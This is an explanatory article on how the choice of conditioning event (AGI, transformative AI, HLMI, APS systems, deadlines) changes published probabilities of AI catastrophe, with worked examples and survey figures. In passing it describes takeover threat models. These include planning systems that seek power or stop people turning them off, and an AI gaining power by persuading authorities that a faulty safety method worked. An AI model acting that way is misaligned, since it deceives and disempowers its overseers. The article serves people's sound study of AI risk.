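# How the choice of conditioning event shifts AI catastrophe probabilities

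## Conditional and unconditional probabilities of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable size. AI researchers, forecasters, economists and philosophers have published many such estimates, often called "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers, lists figures ranging from 10% for Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The subject reached a wider public in September 2026, when, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI researchers publicly acknowledged a nonzero chance that AI will kill off humanity within a decade.

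This spread arises partly because people disagree about the danger and partly because they are answering different questions. Some estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, while others estimate the chance assuming a particular kind of AI arrives first. "10%" and "10% if someone builds AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a label with several competing definitions) look similar in a list, but only the first estimate accounts for the possibility that nobody builds AGI. If the person giving the second estimate thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI and sees little danger without it, their overall estimate is closer to 5%.

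In this section, C stands for catastrophe and E for the conditioning event, which an estimate assumes will happen. The conditional probability P(C|E), read as "the probability of C given E", is the probability of catastrophe assuming that E happens. The unconditional probability, P(C), does not make that assumption.

AI researchers gave both unconditional and conditional probabilities of catastrophe in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The question set no condition, so a respondent could give a low answer just because they doubted that AI would ever become powerful enough. Paul Christiano, who had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI, gave a conditional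 probability in a podcast interview in spring 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he put the odds of doom at perhaps 50-50 "shortly after you have A.I. systems that are human-level", so his estimate assumes that such systems have been built.

### The law of total probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual definition of a conditional probability as the probability that the event and the condition both occur, divided by the probability that the condition occurs.

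P(C|E) = P(C and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is greater than zero

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6. Given that it lands on an odd number, the probability of a 1 is 1/3, because only 1, 3 and 5 remain possible. Similarly, P(C|E) measures how common catastrophe is among the possible worlds where E occurs, whether or not E causes the catastrophe.

Now take all the worlds together. Any catastrophe comes about either in a world where the event happens or in a world where it does not, and never in both, so the two contributions add up:

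P(C) = P(E) × P(C|E) + P(not E) × P(C|not E)

Under the law of total probability, the overall risk of catastrophe depends on four numbers: the chance that the event happens, the risk if it does, the chance that it does not happen, and the risk in that case. The two chances must sum to 1, so a forecaster only needs to choose one of them and the two risks.

The no-event branch, "not E", includes every future in which the event fails to happen within the stated period, and these futures can have little in common. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes two ways in which humanity might never face extremely powerful AI. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers stop the technology from getting there, and in a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research. The paper's time frame is a few thousand years, so a barrier or a ban has to hold for that long. If the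 event is instead "AGI by 2070", the no-event branch also includes a world where AGI arrives in 2071, with no lasting barrier and no ban.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives some event a 50% chance. If it happens, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. If it does not, she puts the risk at 2%. Then

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11

Some people will find it easier to count possible futures. Of 1,000 futures, the event happens in 500, and 100 of those end in catastrophe. It does not happen in the other 500, and 10 of those end in catastrophe. That makes 110 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, or 11%.

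The forecaster can truthfully report either 20%, the risk if the event happens, or 11%, the overall risk, without changing her mind. The overall risk is an average of the risks with and without the event, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, so it must lie between 2% and 20%. Many authors leave out the risk without the event and just multiply P(E) by P(C|E). Here that gives 10%, one percentage point too low. The size of the error depends on how much risk remains if the event doesn't happen.

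A reader who hears only "20%" cannot work out the 11%, because that takes the chance of the event and the risk without it. Going the other way is no easier. Suppose the reader hears "11%" and even happens to know that the risk without the event is 2%. The conditional figure could still be almost anything:

| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 11% |
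| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 47% | 11% |
| 10% | 92% | 11% |

The people in the top and bottom rows have the same p(doom), but they would want quite different things from a government. The one in the top row expects the event and thinks it moderately dangerous, while the one in the bottom row doubts it will happen but thinks it would almost certainly be fatal.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, have a case much like this among their illustrations. They keep p(doom) apart from p(doom|TAI), where TAI is transformative AI, in their usage machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. Their calculation starts with the probability p₁ that TAI arrives within a set period. Next comes the probability p₂ that, having arrived, it takes over the important decisions. After a takeover there are two roads to doom. Either the AI's goals conflict with human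 flourishing from the start (p₃), or they fit at first, go wrong later, and the AI cannot correct them (p₄). Worlds without TAI carry no AI risk in this model, so the total is a product:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If all four probabilities are 0.5, p(doom) is about 19%. If TAI is certain (p₁ = 1) and the other three are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, it is just under 20%. Growiec and Prettner match these two totals to the public estimates of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, though they warn that they invented the component values. Dividing each total by p₁ gives the probability conditional on TAI, which is 37.5% in the first case and 19.5% in the second. Two people could therefore agree on p(doom) to within a percentage point even if one thought TAI was nearly twice as dangerous as the other did.

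Cappelen and colleagues make a similar calculation for someone who is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk at or below 5%, this person must also be at least 75% confident that humanity would survive such AI, either because its goals are harmless or because people can detect and disable the dangerous systems. An unconditional risk of 5% therefore corresponds to a 25% risk conditional on extremely powerful AI.

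### How conditions get lost

People often drop the condition in conversation. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* quoted Christiano's sentence, including its reference to human-level systems, but the headline reported only that one of ChatGPT's creators put the chance of doom at 50%. The headline follows from the quotation only if human-level AI is almost certain to arrive.

Research writing also mixes conditional and unconditional estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) correctly states that the risk this century depends on both how likely superintelligent AI is and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards, but its table of estimates puts both kinds of number in one column. One is an 18% average from a 2014 expert survey for the chance that machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would cause an existential catastrophe, given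 that such machines exist. Another is the philosopher Toby Ord's unconditional estimate of 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI in the 21st century. One forecaster could hold both estimates without contradiction by giving the machines a 56% chance of arriving this century (0.56 × 18% is about 10%) and assuming no AI risk without them.

The same report makes a different mistake when it describes Ord's 10% as conditional on humanity making a serious effort to reduce the risk. According to the report, Ord thought such an effort likely and took it into account. His estimate is therefore unconditional, because it weighs both the worlds where humanity makes the effort and those where it doesn't. A conditional estimate would exclude the worlds without the effort.

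Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) criticizes the use of one term for several different probabilities: that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI, or shortly after superintelligence. King argues that these probabilities could differ widely and depend on different points of disagreement. For example, doubting that language models can ever lead to AGI is a reason to lower the estimates for fixed time periods, but not by itself a reason to lower the estimate conditional on AGI.

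### What counts as catastrophe

King's list mixes deadlines with conditions. The outcome varies too, and a change of outcome can pass for a change of condition if nobody checks. Most estimates use one of these:

- **Extinction.** No humans remain.
- **Existential catastrophe.** This includes extinction, and also outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that analysts worry at least as much about these other outcomes, and compares definitions that turn on lost value with definitions that turn on lost potential.
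- **AI takeover.** AI systems make the decisions that matter and humans can no longer overrule them. This need not be a disaster. In Growiec and Prettner's model a takeover by an AI with good and correctable goals leads to abundance.
- **Death of more than 10% of humanity.** Forecasting tournaments often call this "catastrophic risk". In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes the threshold as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

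Definitions of AI catastrophe vary. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as failures to survive, but not a world where AI holds political control while people still run their private lives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* combined extinction and severe disempowerment in a single survey question. Some surveys use a much lower threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* defines catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, just over 0.1% of people alive.

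Changing the outcome being forecast can change the probability a great deal, even without a conditioning event. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover every cause, not only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Because the outcomes are so different, the gap between 6% for extinction and 62% for this event is not evidence that experts have become ten times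 as worried.

It is safer to check each estimate's outcome, deadline and condition before comparing it with another. From Christiano's interview, for example, Fortune quotes both the 50-50 chance of doom and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. "Doom" can include far more than a takeover with mass death, so the gap between those numbers does not show that Christiano changed his mind.

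### Degrees of belief

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe express people's degrees of confidence, not measured frequencies. Insurers can count house fires, but nobody has a record of how many civilizations survived building AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes degrees of confidence from physical probabilities, such as a radium atom's chance of decaying within a given time, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that no "objective" probability of doom is available, but still treats experts' subjective estimates as useful for setting priorities.

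Two well-informed people can give different probabilities of AI catastrophe, and there may be no data that settles who is right. But each person's answers can be checked for consistency without knowing the future. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the conditioning event happens, a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. By the rules of probability, her overall probability of catastrophe should be 11% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2%). If she says 30%, at least one of her four answers must change to make them consistent.

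It also lets researchers study the condition by itself. Published estimates variously assume AGI, high-level machine intelligence, transformative AI, strategically aware planning systems or the full automation of labor. These events differ in how likely they are and in which futures they include. The question is how changing the event affects the probability when the forecaster and the outcome stay fixed.

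## The events that estimates condition on

Most conditional estimates of AI catastrophe assume one of five events: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the full automation of labor (FAOL), artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI (TAI), or APS systems, which are highly capable systems that make plans and have an accurate picture of what gaining power would achieve. These terms have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably, and two authors may define the same term differently. AI that could do every office job but couldn't wire a house might count as AGI under a definition from 2026, but it wouldn't count as HLMI under the definition in a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

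### High-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labor

Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a questionnaire that they sent to about 550 experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined it as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because those terms were already associated with particular camps, and "human-level intelligence" because it tended to put respondents off.

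This didn't remove every difficulty. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later regretted the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. Farming might be one entry among hundreds on such a list, but it employs a large share of the world's workers.

Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has no cost limit, so a machine that costs a thousand times a worker's wage still counts. They also set no deadline when they asked about the consequences, telling respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". The average answer of 18% for existential catastrophe covers HLMI that arrives in 2500 as well as HLMI that arrives in 2030.

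The research group AI Impacts kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but gave it a much stricter definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". For single tasks in the same survey, such as folding laundry, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

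Machines that matched the typical worker in nearly every profession, but cost twice as much to run as that worker earns, would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but not under the AI Impacts definition. HLMI in the AI Impacts sense might still be a long way off, because machines would also have to beat people at the last few tasks and cost less than they do.

AI Impacts introduced FAOL as another way to ask about the same level of progress as HLMI, and asked a different random group of respondents about it. FAOL arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The only obvious difference is that HLMI refers to tasks and FAOL to occupations. The researchers consider the two events very similar, and they were surprised that in all three surveys the date by which respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving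 was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI.

### Artificial general intelligence

AGI has no founding definition of this kind. When Müller and Bostrom ran their survey, the term was used mainly by a small minority of researchers, as a name for their goal of building general AI directly instead of working on specific problems. A forecast needs a more exact criterion than a research goal does, so forecasters have had to set their own. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), found people using "AGI" for human-level performance, for a human-like ability to learn, and sometimes just for "the big AI thing".

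In 2022 Nick Beckstead of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that would change the fund's mind about AI. One of the fund's views was that, conditional on AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control of AGI. Beckstead asked contestants to imagine a world in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". In that world, for every job a person can do, there is a computer program that can do it for $25 an hour or less, though not necessarily the same program for each job. AGI counts as developed once AI systems cause a change as profound as the one that world would go through.

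In Beckstead's view, AI that automated scientific and technological progress would probably count, even if people still did some jobs, such as providing emotional support. Human extinction caused by AI counts automatically, and so does a drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

That last provision matters a great deal for a conditional estimate. Suppose a fairly narrow AI system that can't do most jobs well gains control of a weapons program and wipes out humanity in 2050. Most definitions would count this as a catastrophe without AGI, but under the Future Fund's definition AGI has arrived, because the catastrophe itself meets the test. Every existential catastrophe that AI causes before the deadline therefore falls in the branch where AGI arrives.

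Other forecasters kept using the fund's definition after FTX went bankrupt, sometimes with small changes that alter the event. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes one such change, in the follow-up survey to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. The survey defined AGI as any scenario in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor or in which AI powers an equally profound change. Under this definition, the ability to substitute is enough, even if every government forbids employers to use the AI, whereas Beckstead's version requires the change to happen.

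Open Philanthropy, a funder that ran a similar contest in 2023, described AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. An AI system that has never learned surgery could still qualify if it could learn it quickly.

### AGI in the 2026 expert panel

The most detailed recent wording comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that passes two tests:

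- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so workers who improve with AI's help don't raise the bar.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

LEAP's event excludes physical work, whereas the Future Fund's scenario includes it. LEAP also limits the system's cost to five times the human wage, while the Future Fund sets a fixed limit of $25 an hour. A system that replaces a $60-an-hour accountant for $250 an hour is within LEAP's limit of $300 but costs ten times the Future Fund's limit. For a clerk who earns $4 an hour, LEAP's limit is stricter, at $20.

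A footnote in the same article dates AGI differently, to the first year in which a system on the market beats the best humans at the great majority of non-physical tasks. This definition sets a higher bar for performance but no cost limit, and AI could meet it while failing in some occupations. The Institute's probabilities are for the longer definition, so that is the one to quote with them.

In Wave 8 of the panel, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming that it happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% probability and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

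The year 2050 is itself conditional, so this does not mean that AGI is more likely than not by 2050. A forecaster who held all of the median expert's views would put the overall chance of agreement at 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065. Without the condition, her estimate would therefore reach 50% between 2050 and 2065.

AGI could also exist before most panelists agreed that it did, since they might argue for years about whether a system had passed both tests. If AI wiped out humanity during that time, an estimate conditioned on LEAP's event would exclude the catastrophe, while one conditioned on the Future Fund's definition would include it.

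The panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. All groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 had AI completing software tasks that take a person 3 to 4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organization METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

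### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) presented "transformative AI" (TAI) as Open Philanthropy's own term when the funder was planning to make AI risk a major priority. Open Philanthropy cared about how many people a development would affect and how deeply, so Karnofsky defined the term by its consequences. TAI is, roughly, AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

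Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI qualifies if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of all wages, at roughly human cost.
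- It is itself the main driver, for example as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon.

Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but noted that neither strictly implies the other.

Karnofsky meant the new term, "transformative AI", to include AI that changes the world while remaining worse than people at many things. As *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes, terms like HLMI and AGI focus concern mostly on systems that are human-like or very general. Karnofsky also wanted to cover, for example, AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the change must still be extremely large, and that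 the term may differ from what others mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

Later authors defined TAI in different ways. Growiec and Prettner's definition, which covers every economically valuable task, is close to HLMI in the AI Impacts sense. The follow-up survey that Hadshar describes replaced the historical comparison with a statistic, defining TAI as any scenario in which inflation-adjusted world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest figure for any earlier full year. An economy growing 15% a year would double in about five years, but one such year is enough to meet the definition. Recovery from a slump doesn't count, because the comparison is with the previous peak.

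The GDP test is much easier to check than a comparison with the industrial revolution, but it picks out a different set of futures. The test doesn't include AI, so a boom with another cause would count. AI that made a dictatorship permanent through surveillance might not count, and AI that killed everyone before the economy took off would not. Beckstead gave a similar reason for not tying AGI to economic growth.

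The GDP test also makes TAI one of the strictest events, although Karnofsky meant it to be mostly a less restrictive term than AGI. In the follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and TAI only 3.8%. Someone may therefore give "transformative AI" a low probability because they doubt that the world economy will grow by 15% in a year, whatever they think about AI's abilities.

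One question in LEAP's Wave 8 was closer to Karnofsky's idea. Panelists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, so 35% to a change at least as large as agriculture. The median expert's answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance that most panelists will agree it exists by 2039 (0.8 × 25%). The comparison is loose because the 35% is an average and the 20% combines two medians. The gap fits Karnofsky's idea that AI might transform the world without being AGI, but it could also be there because the experts expect each other to be slow to agree that AGI exists.

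Defining an event by what AI "precipitates" raises a further problem, which *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* illustrates with two imaginary generations of AI. The 2025 generation would transform the economy in ten years if progress stopped there, while the 2026 generation would do it in one. The 2026 generation therefore causes the transition, although the 2025 generation could have caused the same one if progress had stopped. Whether the older AI counts as transformative depends on facts about the world as well as on the AI, and some forecasters might say that transformative AI already exists because current systems would transform the economy eventually.

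### APS systems

Carlsmith defined APS systems for an argument about the danger that AI systems might seek power over humans and permanently disempower them. APS stands for "advanced, planning, strategically aware", and an APS system has all three properties.

**Advanced capability** means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, provided they almost fully automate those tasks.

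**Agentic planning** means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Writing a business plan on request isn't enough for a language model to qualify, because the model isn't using the plan to choose its own actions.

**Strategic awareness** means that the models a system uses to plan are good enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

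Carlsmith includes the second and third properties because the argument requires them. He worries that a system that plans well enough may see a reason to acquire power, since power helps with almost any objective. That argument gives no reason to expect power-seeking from a system that doesn't plan or doesn't understand what power is.

Carlsmith deliberately set the capability requirement low, and he warned readers to remember when assigning probabilities that some APS systems might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He wanted a condition that dangerous systems would have to meet, and he doubted that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. A threshold high enough to exclude all the harmless systems would also exclude some dangerous ones.

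### The definitions side by side

| Event | Defined by | Work covered | Human standard | Cost limit | Stage | Number of systems | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (2012–13 survey) | Capability | Most professions | Typical human | None | Exists | One | Not required |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Capability | Every task, including physical ones | Human workers | Below human cost | Feasible | Any number | Not required |
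| FAOL | Capability | Every occupation, including physical ones | Human workers | Below human cost | Feasible | Any number | Not required |
| AGI (Future Fund) | Effect, measured against full substitution for labor | All jobs, or any route to an equal change | Anyone who can do the job | $25 an hour in the imagined world | Already changing the world | Any number | Not required |
| AGI (LEAP) | Capability | Non-physical work only | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | On sale | One | Not required |
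| TAI (rough historical definition) | Effect | Any | None | None | Already changing the world | Any number | Not required |
| TAI (GDP test) | Effect | Any | None | None | Visible in world output | Any number | Not required |
| APS systems | Capability and way of working | Some tasks that bring power | Best humans | Financially feasible to build | Feasible | Any number | Required |

No row is the strictest in every column. APS systems must outperform the best humans, but only at some tasks. LEAP's AGI can be expensive and unable to do physical work, but it must be for sale.

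### Which events entail which

One event entails another if the second must happen whenever the first does. Few pairs on this list pass that test.

Machines that beat human workers at every task can also match a typical human in most professions, so the AI Impacts version of HLMI nearly entails the earlier one. The entailment is incomplete because the AI Impacts version requires only that such machines be feasible, while the earlier one requires that they exist, and a lab might be able to build them and decide not to. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, HLMI in the AI Impacts sense also entails FAOL. The reverse is slightly less certain, because some tasks might belong to no occupation.

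HLMI and FAOL don't entail TAI in the rough historical sense. Even if machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people, a ban on using them could prevent the transition. Karnofsky's detailed definition, however, is met if machines exist that could do most jobs as cheaply as people, even if nobody employs them. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI has no cost limit, so it could be too expensive to meet this definition.

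TAI could also arrive without HLMI. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Ajeya Cotra, who forecast the arrival of TAI for Open Philanthropy, called HLMI the stronger condition because machines that only complement human workers could be transformative.

LEAP's AGI could arrive without HLMI or TAI. It might be useless at physical work, fail at a tenth of the tasks in each profession, and cost so much that few employers want it. HLMI doesn't guarantee LEAP's AGI either, because HLMI can be feasible without anyone offering it for sale.

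APS systems don't entail HLMI or AGI, since they need to excel at only some tasks. HLMI makes APS systems more likely, but the definitions don't guarantee them. Machines that can do every task can do strategy and persuasion, but Carlsmith allows that much of this work might not need agentic planning or strategic awareness. He still sees pressure toward both, because these properties are useful for many tasks, building systems that have them may be the most efficient way to automate valuable work, and they may be hard to keep out of sophisticated systems.

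If AI disempowered all of humanity, it would have caused a transition at least as significant as the industrial revolution, and so would count as TAI in the rough historical sense. Carlsmith gave this as a reason for not using TAI in his own argument, since the transformation is "the result, not the cause". Someone who conditions on TAI in this sense assumes that AI changes the world enormously and asks whether the change is a disaster. Conditioning on HLMI or APS systems assumes only that a technology is possible, which leaves open whether anyone will build it, what they will do with it and what will go wrong.

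### Deadlines and side conditions

Two people who share a definition may still condition on different things, because estimates often include further assumptions. Müller and Bostrom asked for the date of HLMI, assuming that science continues without major negative disruption. AI Impacts attached the same assumption to its HLMI question but not to its FAOL question. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* recommends that surveys make clear whether respondents should assume that no catastrophe comes first, and whether they should give the date when the AI is feasible or the date when it arrives.

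A side condition can account for the entire difference between two estimates. In 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, together gave an 81% chance of TAI by 2100 and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100, using the Future Fund's definition of AGI. The gap doesn't necessarily mean they thought TAI more likely, because the TAI question excluded worlds in which a catastrophe comes before TAI, and the AGI question did not. If they had regarded TAI and AGI as the same event and put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at 10%, the overall probability would be 0.9 × 81%, or about 73%.

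## How a stricter or looser event changes the number

Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and also the risk if machines become able to do every job. If her definition of AGI is loose enough, the second event can't happen without the first, so the second is stricter. Her two estimates may be far apart, and either may be higher.

### The rule for nested events

Call the looser event L and the stricter event S. In some of the futures where L happens, S happens too, and in the rest it doesn't. Adding up the catastrophes in both groups gives

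P(C and L) = P(C and S) + P(C and L without S)

Dividing everything by P(L) turns this into a statement about conditional figures:

P(C|L) = w × P(C|S) + (1 − w) × P(C|L without S)

Here w is P(S) / P(L), the share of L futures in which S also happens. The figure for the looser event is therefore a weighted average of the figure for the stricter event and the figure for futures that meet only the looser one. This is the law of total probability applied only to L futures.

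Take a forecaster who imagines 1,000 possible futures up to 2100:

| What happens by 2100 | Futures | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| AGI, but never full automation | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| AGI and full automation | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Her overall risk is 102 in 1,000, or 10.2%. AGI arrives in 800 of the 1,000 futures, and 100 of those 800 end in catastrophe, so her risk given AGI is 12.5%. Her risk is 20% given full automation and 5% given AGI without full automation. Half of the AGI futures reach full automation, so w is 0.5, and the rule gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%.

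Rearranging the rule gives the gap between the two figures:

P(C|S) − P(C|L) = (1 − w) × [P(C|S) − P(C|L without S)]

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 percentage points. If 99% of AGI futures led to full automation, the gap would be at most one percentage point, because the two conditions would cover almost the same futures.

### Milder worlds dilute the risk

The forecaster's figure falls from 20% to 12.5% when the condition changes from full automation to AGI, because the looser condition adds 400 futures in which AI never learns to do every job and the risk is only 5%. Carlsmith describes the same effect when he warns that some APS systems might not be very threatening.

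How much the milder worlds matter depends on w, which is a forecast about technology, not danger. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several disagreements, including whether AGI will quickly turn into superintelligence. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 30% if superintelligence arrives and 2% if AI stops at AGI. If one thinks AGI has a 90% chance of leading to superintelligence, her risk estimate given AGI is 27.2%. If the other thinks the chance is 20%, his estimate is 7.6%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than three, even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of AI is.

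### Catastrophes that come first

A stricter event usually takes longer to reach, and a catastrophe along the way may prevent it. Suppose the forecaster decides that half of the 80 catastrophes in her last group would strike after AGI arrives but before machines can do every job. Those 40 futures never reach full automation, so they move to the middle group.

| Group | Originally | After the change |
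|---|---|---|
| AGI, but never full automation | 20 of 400 (5%) | 60 of 440 (13.6%) |
| AGI and full automation | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 360 (11.1%) |
| All futures with AGI | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |

Her overall risk is still 10.2%, because she has changed her mind only about when the catastrophes happen. But her figure given full automation has dropped from 20% to 11.1%, which is below her unchanged 12.5% given AGI. In the altered example, a world must survive a dangerous period to reach full automation, and the conditional figure leaves out the worlds that don't. With these numbers, the full-automation figure falls below the AGI figure once at least 35 of the 80 catastrophes happen before full automation.

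Whether this would happen in reality depends on which abilities AI gains first and how quickly people use them. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) criticizes forecasters who date the arrival of powerful AI by economic growth, for example by the first time world output doubles in a year. He cares instead about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and he thinks there's a good chance it comes years before growth speeds up.

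His argument is partly about cost and delay. To accelerate the whole economy, AI may have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies may have to design robots, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining control of a political faction might take only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. If its developers used a faulty safety method, the AI might gain power without openly seizing it, just by persuading the authorities that the method had worked. Governments could also keep their best AI secret, so it would add little to world output.

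Kokotajlo offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth only picked up around 1850. He grants that the analogy is far from perfect and that the point of no return could also coincide with the economic acceleration or come years after it. Christiano has argued for a slower path, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If the economy changes that much before AI can take control, few catastrophes will precede the change and this effect will be small.

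A catastrophe that starts before the conditioning event doesn't always prevent it. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI passes the point of no return first, and then economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. A condition based on growth would include that future because the growth still happens. It would exclude such a future only if the catastrophe prevented the growth or the question's wording ruled it out. Some forecasters add wording for this, such as "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe".

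### Deadlines select early arrivals

The rule for nested events also applies to deadlines, because "AGI by 2050" is a stricter event than "AGI by 2100" even if the definition of AGI is the same. Suppose AGI arrives by 2050 in 250 of the forecaster's 800 AGI futures, and 45 of those end in catastrophe. It arrives later in the other 550, and 55 of those end in catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe is then 18% given AGI by 2050, 10% given AGI between 2050 and 2100, and still 12.5% given AGI by 2100.

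Eli Lifland, a forecaster who posts as elifland on the forum LessWrong, published estimates of this kind in 2022. He divided the future into five periods and gave, for each, the chance that AGI would arrive then and the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if it did. The risk fell steadily from 65% for AGI before 2025 to 45% for AGI after 2060. Combining his periods gives a figure for each deadline:

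| Condition | Chance of the condition | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2030 | 9% | 60.6% |
| AGI before 2040 | 37% | 56.4% |
| AGI before 2060 | 62% | 53.8% |
| AGI at any time | 100% | 50.5% |

Lifland's chances for the five periods add up to 100%, so his calculation assumes that AGI will arrive, and the last row is also his overall risk. The ten-point difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from the deadline. He expected extra time to help mainly by giving researchers longer to solve the technical problem of making AI pursue the right goals. He was less sure that it would help governments and companies coordinate, since the leading developers by then might care less about the problem.

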